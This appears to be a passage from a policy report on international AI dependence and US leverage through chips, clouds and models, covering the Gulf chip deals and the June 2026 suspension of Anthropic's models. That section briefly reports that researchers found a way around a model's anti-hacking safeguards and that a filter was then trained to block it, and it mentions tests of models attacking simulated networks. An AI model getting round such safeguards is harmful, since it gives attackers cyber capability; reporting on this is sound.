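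Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how often this happens. In 2024 they searched for projects in 193 countries by putting a standard question to an AI search tool, then searched manually where necessary. They checked every entry by hand and found 775 existing or planned projects outside the United States, spread across 123 countries and worth $360 billion in total. They used investment value as a rough measure of computing capacity because few owners publish how many chips they have.

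| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other company operating in its own country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for nearly half of the investment, because they run the biggest ones. The Chinese figures include data centers inside China. Outside China, projects run by Chinese companies made up only 1 percent of the value, mostly in Africa and South Asia. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share of all investment at about 53 percent, but they seem to have counted Chinese companies operating in China as foreign. Without those companies, the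 share is about 49 percent.

The American position in chips was stronger still. Every AI project whose processors the researchers could identify used at least some American-designed ones. They don't report how many projects that was, but the finding suggests that a country with its own operator usually still depended on the United States for its next delivery of chips.

Only five countries, Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia, had both American and Chinese operators. Elsewhere, a government in a dispute with the United States or China could not move its work to a local data center run by an operator from the other country. Building its own could take longer than planned, since about 12 percent of the projects had suffered serious setbacks such as delays or cancellations. In Malaysia and Pakistan, the figure was 30 percent.

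Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding the American-operated 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent gives

*0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76*

so they suggest that Washington might have a legal claim over about 76 percent of world capacity. The errors in this figure run in both directions. It treats every project without an identified operator as non-American, and if those projects had the same mix as the rest, the result would be nearly 90 percent. But public information on Chinese data centers is scarce, and the 54 percent comes from a count of hyperscale data centers, the very large kind in which American companies are strongest.

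The study also groups together companies with different kinds of control. It counts a company as an operator if it runs the site or provides cloud services there. The American company Equinix, for example, mostly rents space to customers who bring their own servers. It could lock customers out or cut the power, but it doesn't administer their software as Amazon or Microsoft would.

A legal claim does not guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues note that the outcome depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between the governments. A host country can order a company to keep running a service that the company's home country has ordered it to stop. The company would have to break one country's law, and it would probably obey the country where it has more to lose.

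### Cloud services and data held abroad

Dependence on cloud services is less like debt than dependence on chips, data centers or models. The provider usually owns the machines and runs the software, so it can stop the service and cut off the customer's access to its data at the same time. A hospital, for example, could lose its appointment system within minutes.

Moving to another cloud is hard because customers have built their data, workflows, security processes and staff skills around the first one (Marciniak, 2026, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*). The data may be the easiest part to move. A tax office that wrote its fraud checks to use one company's database and identity tools would have to rewrite and test them, then retrain the people who run them. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) quotes observers who say that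 European governments and companies rarely manage to move a service even from one American provider to another. The observers are giving an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits the way these systems are built.

A provider's home state may have power over a foreign customer through access to its data. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the authorities demand data that an American provider controls, even if the provider stores it abroad, and Chinese law also requires companies to hand over data held outside China. A government that makes its hospitals keep patient records in a local data center may therefore still leave them within a foreign government's reach. *Sovereign AI* (2025) distinguishes such data localization from data sovereignty, which also requires control over the technology that stores and processes the data.

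Access to data lets a state gather information, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and the customer may never know. This access is not leverage in itself, but it becomes leverage if the state uses what it has learned to make a threat.

The other power is to order the provider to stop providing the service, which requires a different legal basis, such as sanctions or export controls. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, foreigners' remote use of American software services had not generally counted as an export until the United States forced the withdrawal of two closed models in June 2026. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of controlled chips over the internet. If it passes, a country that rents American chips remotely instead of importing them could still need the US government's permission.

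### Closed models

A supplier can withdraw a closed model as quickly as a cloud service, but some customers can replace the model almost as quickly. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to most companies' models, a buyer changes models by editing one line of text. Zhang, Zhang and Xu tracked sales there from 2024 to 2026 in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). A leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96 percent within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share.

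OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Large organizations with negotiated contracts don't appear in the data, and organizations that have tested a model inside their own systems switch more slowly. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11 percent of companies' teams had changed model provider in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from an existing provider. A government department is probably more like these companies than like OpenRouter's customers.

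A company can stay with a supplier without being trapped. Companies rarely replace one AI developer with another, but they often add a second. A company that already uses two can move work between them in a dispute.

Most of the cost of switching AI providers comes from the software and data around the model. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) identifies several things that tie customers to a provider. Each provider has its own format for letting a model operate other software, so a customer who switches may have to write adapters. Providers also store the model's memory of past work and documents indexed for search by meaning, and both can be costly to export. These ties can strengthen even as the price of using the model falls.

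Moving the conversation history itself to a new provider costs little. Providers keep recently processed text in a cache and charge much less when the customer sends it again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) found that sending a history of 200,000 tokens (the chunks of text by which providers bill) to a new provider cost about 26 times as much as reusing it at the old one. The difference applied only to the first request, because the new provider then cached the text too. Without its cache, the old provider would have charged more than the new one.

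*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025, although open-weight models reached some 90 percent of their performance for a fraction of the price. The paper takes this as a sign of switching costs. But switching is especially easy on OpenRouter, so many buyers may have thought the better performance was worth the higher price. By Akimitsu's count, Chinese open-weight models had about 66 percent of activity there by July 2026, so whatever had kept buyers on closed models did not last long.

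Customers can also practice switching suppliers when developers retire old models. Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically announce a model's retirement after eleven months and stop serving it after sixteen, so a ministry that uses closed models has to move to a new one every year or two. If it tests other suppliers' models each time, it will know how to switch, but it will learn much less if it always takes the same company's next version.

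A buyer that switches to a different company may still depend on a supplier under the same government. Akimitsu counted 164 leading models released in 2025, of which 79 came from Chinese organizations, 68 from American ones and 17 from the rest of the world. Marciniak adds that models from different developers may run on the same cloud or the same maker's chips. Buying one closed model through two clouds offers even less protection, because an order for the developer to withdraw the model removes it from both.

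### Open-weight models

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a customer that has downloaded it. The developer's government can restrict future releases, and the developer can stop publishing improvements, but the existing copy will keep working as well as it does now. A customer that loses its supplier falls behind gradually, as better models appear elsewhere. In this respect the model resembles a road that a borrower has already built, although the model becomes obsolete much sooner, within a year or two.

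Running a downloaded model still takes chips. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than any single chip can hold in memory. A government that runs such a model on a rented foreign cloud is still exposed to pressure from the cloud provider's government, though no longer from the model developer's. *Sovereign AI* also warns that later updates and links to outside services can gradually bring foreign dependence back into a model that began as domestic.

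An open-weight model can reduce a supplier's leverage even if hardly anyone uses it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that such models influence the market mainly by being a credible alternative. The same should apply to political threats. If a ministry uses a better closed model every day, a threat to withdraw it will be less effective as long as the supplier knows the ministry can switch to an open one. To switch, the ministry needs the hardware to run the open model and must have tested the change.

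### What a tested backup is worth

Invented numbers show how much preparation matters. A foreign AI service is worth $10 million a month to a government. Without preparation, the government needs two months to replace it and would spend $5 million on the switch. By the earlier formula, the most it should concede to keep the service is

*$10 million × 2 + $5 million = $25 million*

Now suppose that it keeps a tested backup, which it can bring into use in a quarter of a month for $1 million. The ceiling becomes

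*$10 million × 0.25 + $1 million = $3.5 million*

The backup has reduced the threat's value by 86 percent. If carrying out the threat would cost the supplier more than $3.5 million in revenue and reputation, the supplier could no longer frighten the government much.

The example leaves out the cost of keeping the backup ready, which the government pays even if no threat comes. It also assumes that the substitute is as good as the original. If the substitute were worth $1 million a month less and the gap lasted two years, the government would lose roughly another $24 million. The threat would then be worth about $27.5 million despite the backup, more than in the first calculation, where the government was unprepared.

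Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test by British and American government institutes in which models tried to break into a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. A tax office that uses AI to answer routine letters might hardly notice this difference, but an agency that uses it to find weaknesses in its own networks could.

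The two-month estimate also assumes that only one customer is looking for a replacement. If a supplier's government cut off a whole region, thousands of organizations would compete for the same spare chips and engineers, and some backups that had worked in tests would turn out to rely on that supplier.

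## What the United States has obtained in exchange for AI exports

The United States has bargained most openly over chips, because exporters often need a government license to ship them. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) described three strategies then competing in Washington: keeping advanced AI within a small club of allies, spreading American technology as fast as possible, and trading access for political and technological concessions. The United States has since tried all three. It has obtained concessions, but the best-documented ones concern AI itself, such as whose equipment a buyer installs, who can monitor the buyer's data centers and perhaps who owns the buyer.

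### The AI Diffusion rule

The Biden administration published its three-tier Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion five days before leaving office in January 2025. The top tier contained 18 close allies. A typical country in the large middle tier could import the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced processors through 2027, plus small orders that did not count toward the cap. The cap doubled if the country's government signed an agreement with Washington on security and export controls.

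The offer to double the cap was a direct use of entry leverage, since Washington had created the scarcity it was offering to relieve. But the ranking offended friendly governments. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland, which hosts thousands of American troops, was in the middle tier, and the European Commission protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

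The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was also in the middle tier. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee later reported that removing the caps let the UAE receive three or four times as many advanced chips as before.

The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025 that it was rescinding the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the rule in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the government never enforced it. No country reached a cap, so nobody can say what governments would have conceded to have one raised.

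The Commerce Department kept enforcing license requirements for advanced chips going to certain groups of countries, including China and most of the Gulf. The November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had decided that these five countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips ending up elsewhere.

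Companies headquartered in the United States don't need the new licenses as long as they file certain reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a license to buy chips that an American competitor can install in a nearby data center without one. The exemption favors the operators that the U.S. government could most easily order to stop serving a customer later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that countries tolerating evasion of the rule could face import restrictions or a lower status in the American export control system. The threat links chips to access to the American market, much like the joint threats that Clayton and colleagues describe. It is too recent to know whether it will work.

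### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration's main alternative to caps was to make American AI easier to buy. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which told the Commerce Department to create a program to promote complete packages of AI technology abroad. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, explained the reasoning at an event described in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*. He said many foreign governments struggle to choose among American technology products, while Chinese companies sell simple, ready-to-use packages.

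The call for proposals opened on April 1, 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026), a group of companies had to name one lead member and offer all of the following:

- hardware designed for AI
- systems for handling and labeling data
- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for particular industries or uses

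Foreign companies could join within limits, and applicants had to disclose links to "countries of concern". Applicants were also asked under the executive order how much of the hardware came from American factories and who would build, own and operate the infrastructure. The answers matter for leverage because Washington might find it harder to switch off a package with a foreign operator.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) describes two routes into the program. A "pre-set" group covers the whole AI stack and makes a standing offer to many countries. An "on-demand" group forms around one deal and needs to supply only the layers the customer wants. Approved groups get diplomatic help, priority in export license reviews and better access to federal loans.

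The program has run late from the start. The executive order set a deadline of October 21, 2025 to start collecting proposals, but the call for them came more than five months late. Companies had until June 30 to apply. Commerce planned to take up to 14 days to check each application for completeness and another 60 to decide, so the last decisions were due by mid-September. It named the first 33 groups on November 16, about two months later.

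IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that sellers submitted 78 applications to the program, three times what officials had expected, and that officials worried about having too few staff.

The November announcement approved 33 groups of sellers, but no deals. One group is led by the software company Salesforce, which is offering AI agents that run on its own cloud system. American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a "menu", according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). (The program's new name uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI.) Applications for on-demand deals opened only on November 30. A group's approval doesn't show that any country has bought its package or conceded anything to get it.

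Government loans might give Washington bargaining power where buyers don't need an export license. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) lends to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantees their loans. It had about $101 billion left under its $135 billion limit on outstanding financing. But in mid-2026 it had not announced any customers for its AI program, or the amount or terms of the first loans, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*.

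The sums are also small for the AI industry. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that EXIM and the government's development finance agency together have about $305 billion to commit over six years, or $51 billion a year. The largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026. The two agencies must also finance roads, power plants and mines, and EXIM's leaders have suggested that energy and minerals could take all of its remaining capacity.

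A more basic doubt is whether the program changes what companies would do anyway. In the Gulf, American companies needed licenses, so Washington could demand something in return. But a government that can already buy the same cloud service from Amazon has no reason to make a political concession for it. IAPS notes that the program's effect is hard to predict where companies can export without it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) similarly argue in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that it could end up approving deals that industry would have pursued without government help.

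Cheap loans could still make a difference in a poor country that Washington cares about more than investors do. IFP recommends concentrating on contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. But Commerce announced the new license requirements for Brazil and Indonesia on the same day as its 33 groups. Faster license reviews now matter more to sellers with customers there. The combination also gives both countries reason to worry about relying on American chips, and IFP had already warned that many governments want the technology without the dependence.

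### The United Arab Emirates

The best evidence of what the United States can obtain in exchange for its chips comes from G42, an Emirati company. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. In return, G42 gave assurances about how it would govern its technology and removed Huawei equipment from its systems. McKinley wrote in War on the Rocks that White House officials supported the deal because it pushed G42 away from Huawei. A separate license for chips at a Microsoft-run site in the UAE limited access by people from embargoed countries.

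President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025 and reached a much larger agreement. The two governments announced a campus with five gigawatts of data centers, starting with one gigawatt (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). A preliminary agreement would let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. In March, the UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

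In October 2025, the first approvals for companies in the UAE reportedly left out G42, and its talks with the Commerce Department dragged on (Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*). In November, Commerce allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions*, 2025).

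G42 had to accept close American supervision. Its Regulated Technology Environment is a set of security and compliance controls that American officials approved. The State Department said in April 2026 that the system was already operating and that G42 and its American partners were exploring an additional monitoring tool. The department tied continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

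In July 2026 the Commerce Department went much further. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies import advanced AI chips without a license. It does the same for G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies that operate in the country, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Commerce also promised to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, still need licenses.

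The rule moved the UAE into a group of mostly NATO members and other close allies. The UAE is the only member outside the international agreements that coordinate export controls, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). It gained military, satellite and nuclear technology as well as chips.

G42 and Core42's permission is less secure than the government's. It expires on April 6, 2027 unless Commerce decides otherwise, and the companies must apply to keep it if they have not become American by then. G42's executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

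A sale would be the largest concession so far. It would also help turn entry leverage into cut-off leverage. The United States claims authority over American companies wherever they operate, so Washington could give orders to the company running the data centers even after all the chips had arrived. But the talks were exploratory, and the UAE would still control the land, the power supply and the police.

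Construction has also fallen behind. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the first 200 megawatts would be finished by September 2026. In December 2026, the builders announced that they had completed the two buildings for this capacity and were starting to test the site (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). That capacity is a fifth of the first gigawatt and 4 percent of the planned campus.

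The campus may never be built as originally planned. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the UAE decided to replace the single site with a network of smaller, protected ones after Iran named the campus as a target. The builders, however, say they are preparing the next phase at the existing site.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's public investment fund launched the AI company Humain in May 2025, the month of Trump's visit. During the trip, the White House announced a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States. In November, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized Humain to buy up to 35,000 chips, the same number as G42, under similar security and reporting conditions.

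American influence is harder to see in Saudi Arabia's case. Humain was new, so it had no long relationship with Huawei to end. Saudi Arabia had invested in Chinese AI, including $400 million in the developer Zhipu AI, and Huawei runs a cloud region in Riyadh. The kingdom did not get the status that Commerce gave the UAE in July 2026, so Washington still has more to offer it.

Qatar reached its agreement on November 23, 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department will authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Two-thirds are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate, and the rest are for the state AI company QAI. The agreement sets rules for physical and remote access and requires operators to check who their customers are.

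| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main American conditions | Removal of Huawei equipment (G42), monitoring, security rules | Security and reporting | Security, remote access and customer checks |
| Investment promised or announced | $1.4 trillion over ten years | $600 billion | Economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, part of it investment |
| American permission | License-free chips for the government and approved companies | Up to 35,000 chips for Humain | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 |
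| Position in late 2026 | In force; G42's and Core42's approval expires in April 2027 | Outside the group the UAE joined in July | Newly agreed |

The chip figures are limits on what the companies may buy, not counts of chips delivered. By July 2026 the UAE had received at least a first batch, according to Gulf News coverage linked in Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*.

The investment totals deserve even more caution. The UAE's pledge averages $140 billion a year, or about a quarter of its annual economic output. The Qatari figure is more than five times Qatar's annual output. The July 2026 rule values Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion but gives no figure for how much of this the UAE has already spent. Announcements on that scale are poor evidence of what the United States received, though they may have pleased the White House.

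### Whether the chips changed what Gulf governments did

Some of what Washington obtained was probably in the Gulf states' interest anyway. Their investment funds own large foreign portfolios and American AI companies were attractive to investors, so some of the promised money would surely have gone to the United States without any dispute over chips.

The UAE's help against Iran is an even weaker example of leverage from AI exports. The July rule cites the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. But the United States and the UAE had been working together against Iran for decades. The rule also suggests that the UAE may have influenced the United States, since it helped with a war and then got easier access to chips.

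G42's removal of Huawei equipment is much harder to explain this way. The company had chosen that equipment and gave it up when American partners and officials wanted it to. It may have decided that Nvidia chips and Microsoft's money were worth more, but changing a buyer's decision by offering a benefit is also leverage. The monitoring of its data centers is similarly hard to explain. G42 might have adopted some security measures to reassure private customers, but it would have had little reason to seek the US government's approval for them.

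The Gulf states also had leverage, because they could offer American companies cheap energy, land and capital when all three were scarce. MGX, for example, was considering raising up to $50 billion from outside investors. If Washington had refused every export license, American chipmakers would have lost sales and American cloud companies would have lost sites and financing, so both had a reason to lobby Washington on the buyers' behalf.

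The UAE used these advantages to get broad access to American technology before making most of the investment it had promised. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the July rule would end debates inside the administration over licenses for companies such as G42. Those debates had slowed G42 down, but they had also given Washington chances to ask for more.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, suspects that private interests played a part in the decision. She objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump crypto company. Her statement does not establish that the purchase influenced the decision. If it did, the UAE had leverage over American policy, and the July rule is weak evidence of how much bargaining power chips provide.

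The Gulf states gained less bargaining power from Chinese suppliers than from their own money. Saudi Arabia increased its joint ventures with the Chinese companies Alibaba and SenseTime while American restrictions were in place, and some Gulf customers used Huawei's offers to negotiate better terms. But Winter-Levy judged in 2024 that China could not make enough advanced chips for itself and was unlikely to export many. G42 apparently agreed, since it kept making concessions to get American chips.

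American pressure may become less effective as more chips arrive. IFP prefers American-run cloud services to direct chip sales in countries that are not close allies, partly so that the United States keeps control after delivery. The terms for Qatar also favor American operators, which get twice as many chips as QAI. In the UAE, the monitoring system and the possible change of ownership would also help the United States keep control.

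More computing capacity in the Gulf also gives host governments something to withhold. Winter-Levy reports fears that a host could seize a data center, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. A seizure seems unlikely while hosts still want new chips every few years. A milder threat, such as delaying power for the next building, would be more believable and could worry an American company that had promised the capacity to its customers.

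Washington can still renew its bargaining power by granting permissions that expire, as it did for G42, or by changing the rules. Commerce can change the rules quickly because the export control law exempts it from giving advance notice or inviting comments, but if it does this too often, the permissions it offers will be worth less to buyers. The Gulf agreements are hard to repeat. IFP notes that American officials spent a year on intensive talks with the UAE before Trump's visit, and they cannot do that in dozens of countries at once.

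### How the conditions compare with Chinese loans

Chinese lenders also set conditions before they lend, mainly to ensure repayment. American conditions in the Gulf instead protect technology by keeping Chinese equipment out, preventing chips from reaching China and letting American officials check how companies use the chips.

China and the United States have mostly used these terms to protect the transaction and to keep out a rival. China Development Bank pressed Argentina to keep a Chinese dam project, and the United States got G42 to drop Huawei. The American demand had a wider strategic purpose, since it limited China's position in a third country. But neither demand required a government to change its position on a war, a border or a UN vote.

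In its Gulf chip deals, the United States has made no public demand comparable to Beijing's demand over Taiwan. In March 2026, it could have made chip exports conditional on support for the war on Iran, but the UAE was hostile to Iran long before it needed Nvidia's processors.

Buyers keep needing new chips, so Washington should get more chances to set new terms than a lender does. It gives up those chances if it promises in advance to approve the exports. Under the July 2026 rule, G42 has to ask for approval again by April 2027, but the Emirati government does not.

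## What happened when suppliers cut off access

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to keep foreigners off its two newest AI models, and within hours nobody could use them. In the Gulf, Washington had bargained over chips that buyers did not yet have, but this order took away models that people around the world were already using. Access returned in less than three weeks, too short a time to show much about lasting leverage. Older cases provide more evidence: the loss of an email account at the International Criminal Court, American chip sales to China, and Europe's long effort to stop relying on GPS.

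### The order of June 12

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 only three days earlier. They share an underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that used it to defend software.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a second model for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order came in a letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and gave no details of the danger. Because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

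Washington's order made no exception for allies. The Spectator Australia's *America's Anthropic blackout won't make the world safer* (2026) objected that it treated a researcher in London and a developer in Tokyo as equally dangerous. The policy group Social Cyber says Washington did not consult NATO members or its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method could turn the model into a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read software and repair its flaws, and that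 it had found only minor ones.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If so, Chinese hackers already had the capability that the order withheld. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government's next steps are consistent with it. Commerce lifted the controls after the company trained a filter that blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so Fable was slightly less useful when it returned.

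Press reports suggested another reason for the order. According to Social Cyber, Anthropic did not have the administration's approval when it gave Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company with links to China. If that contributed to the order, the dispute was partly over who decides which foreigners may use a powerful model.

Some American organizations got access back first, when the government let them use Mythos again on June 26. DW describes them as a small group of cybersecurity firms. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 30 that the company no longer needed a license for either model, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organizations waited longer for Mythos while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

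### A new use of export law

Export controls usually apply to goods that leave the country or to technical knowledge that reaches a foreigner. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The department can send these letters without consulting the public, and had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein calls the June order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

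Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis odd. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. It is also doubtful that Fable's users receive an export, because they get answers to their questions but never see the model's parameters or code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls.

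Commerce could reply that a foreign company can send a model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train its own, a practice called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that this would be enough, because the rules already exempt a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program does not count as an export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

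Rozenshtein has more sympathy for the government's case. Some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology, but that would only justify blocking those answers. To ban all questions from foreigners, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters did not work.

The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, so evidently many members thought existing law did not cover remote use. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23, and Commerce withdrew it a week later.

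The legal doubts did little to protect foreign customers. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours, so the US government was able to cut customers off for weeks on uncertain authority. Keeping up a threat for a year would be harder, because courts would have time to rule on whether it was legal.

### What Washington asked for, and from whom

Washington cited security concerns and did not ask Britain, Japan or Germany to change any policy in return for access. The case is therefore good evidence that the United States can deny its allies a service, but it provides no evidence that the United States can coerce them this way.

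The order did put pressure on Anthropic. 9to5Mac quotes an Axios report that the administration had earlier tried and failed to stop the model's release. To get the controls lifted, the company promised to look for and address security risks. It also offered government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, help from its technical staff and significant computing capacity. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, so it might have offered some of this anyway, but the timing suggests that the order at least made it do so sooner.

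A demand on allies would probably have failed. Customers had been using Fable for three days, hardly long enough to build anything important on it, and they could return to an older model or a rival's the same evening. Both the monthly loss and the replacement time in the earlier formula were close to zero. Mythos was harder to replace. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, argues that the order hurt people who defend against hackers, though it was meant to stop the hackers themselves.

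The order was also clumsy. It applied by nationality, and shutting out foreigners meant shutting out Americans too. Online companies can refuse accounts by country, so an order against customers in one country would be much easier to obey, and the company would lose far less business at home.

### How governments and customers reacted

Like many foreign critics, Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the best models is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw in days, even from allies. Others objected that US policy was inconsistent. On June 2, President Trump had ordered agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing new models by August 1. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the Commerce Department used compulsion instead ten days later. On July 2, Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's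 Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

In another commentary, CEPA judged foreign doubts about American suppliers justified. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Which Governments Are Building Formal Responses to US AI Export Authority* reports that an American trading partner's head of government responded publicly, and that the export rules had no way to exempt allies.

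Such statements are easy to make, and there is much less evidence that customers switched suppliers. CEPA wrote that Chinese competitors were gaining ground, and Akimitsu found that Chinese open-weight models had come to account for most of the activity on OpenRouter by July. But a change that large probably did not happen in three weeks. Lower prices and better Chinese models are more likely causes.

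Many governments had also started preparing before June. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, counted nearly 130 government-backed projects to build national AI in more than 50 countries by January 2026, up from roughly 40 in about 30 countries in 2024. Several companies had told the Commerce Department that its AI exports program should address the risk of Washington withdrawing access. The White House science office had offered no guarantee against withdrawal. The European Commission's framework for judging cloud services already favored those less dependent on foreign technology.

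A purchasing rule or national model announced after June is therefore weak evidence that the cut-off changed anything. It would be stronger evidence if a government that had planned to buy an American model signed with another supplier instead and gave the June order as its reason.

### The prosecutor's email

The United States had a clear political aim in its dispute with the International Criminal Court. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defense minister, Yoav Gallant. President Trump authorized sanctions in February 2025, which were first applied to the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies that provided him with services risked penalties.

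In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. In both versions, only Khan lost his email. Microsoft did not specify in its statement whether the company or the court's staff disconnected him.

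The sanctions did not get Washington what it wanted in 2025. The warrants were still in force in December, although Washington had added several of the court's judges to the sanctions list during the year. Losing his email was only part of the pressure on Khan, because the sanctions also cut him off from his bank accounts in Britain. He went on leave that May, not because of the sanctions but because of an inquiry into allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denies.

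In October 2025, about eight months after the sanctions began, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns. The report described only a plan, but few organizations have had such a strong reason to complete the switch.

European politicians cited the case as proof that an American company could disconnect a public official in Europe, which alarmed many more people than the case affected. Two weeks before the AP report, Microsoft had promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. That promise would matter if the US government tried to shut down a ministry's services, but it is less clear that it would help one person under sanctions, because Microsoft could lose the case or decide that a single account was not worth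 a lawsuit.

### American chips in China

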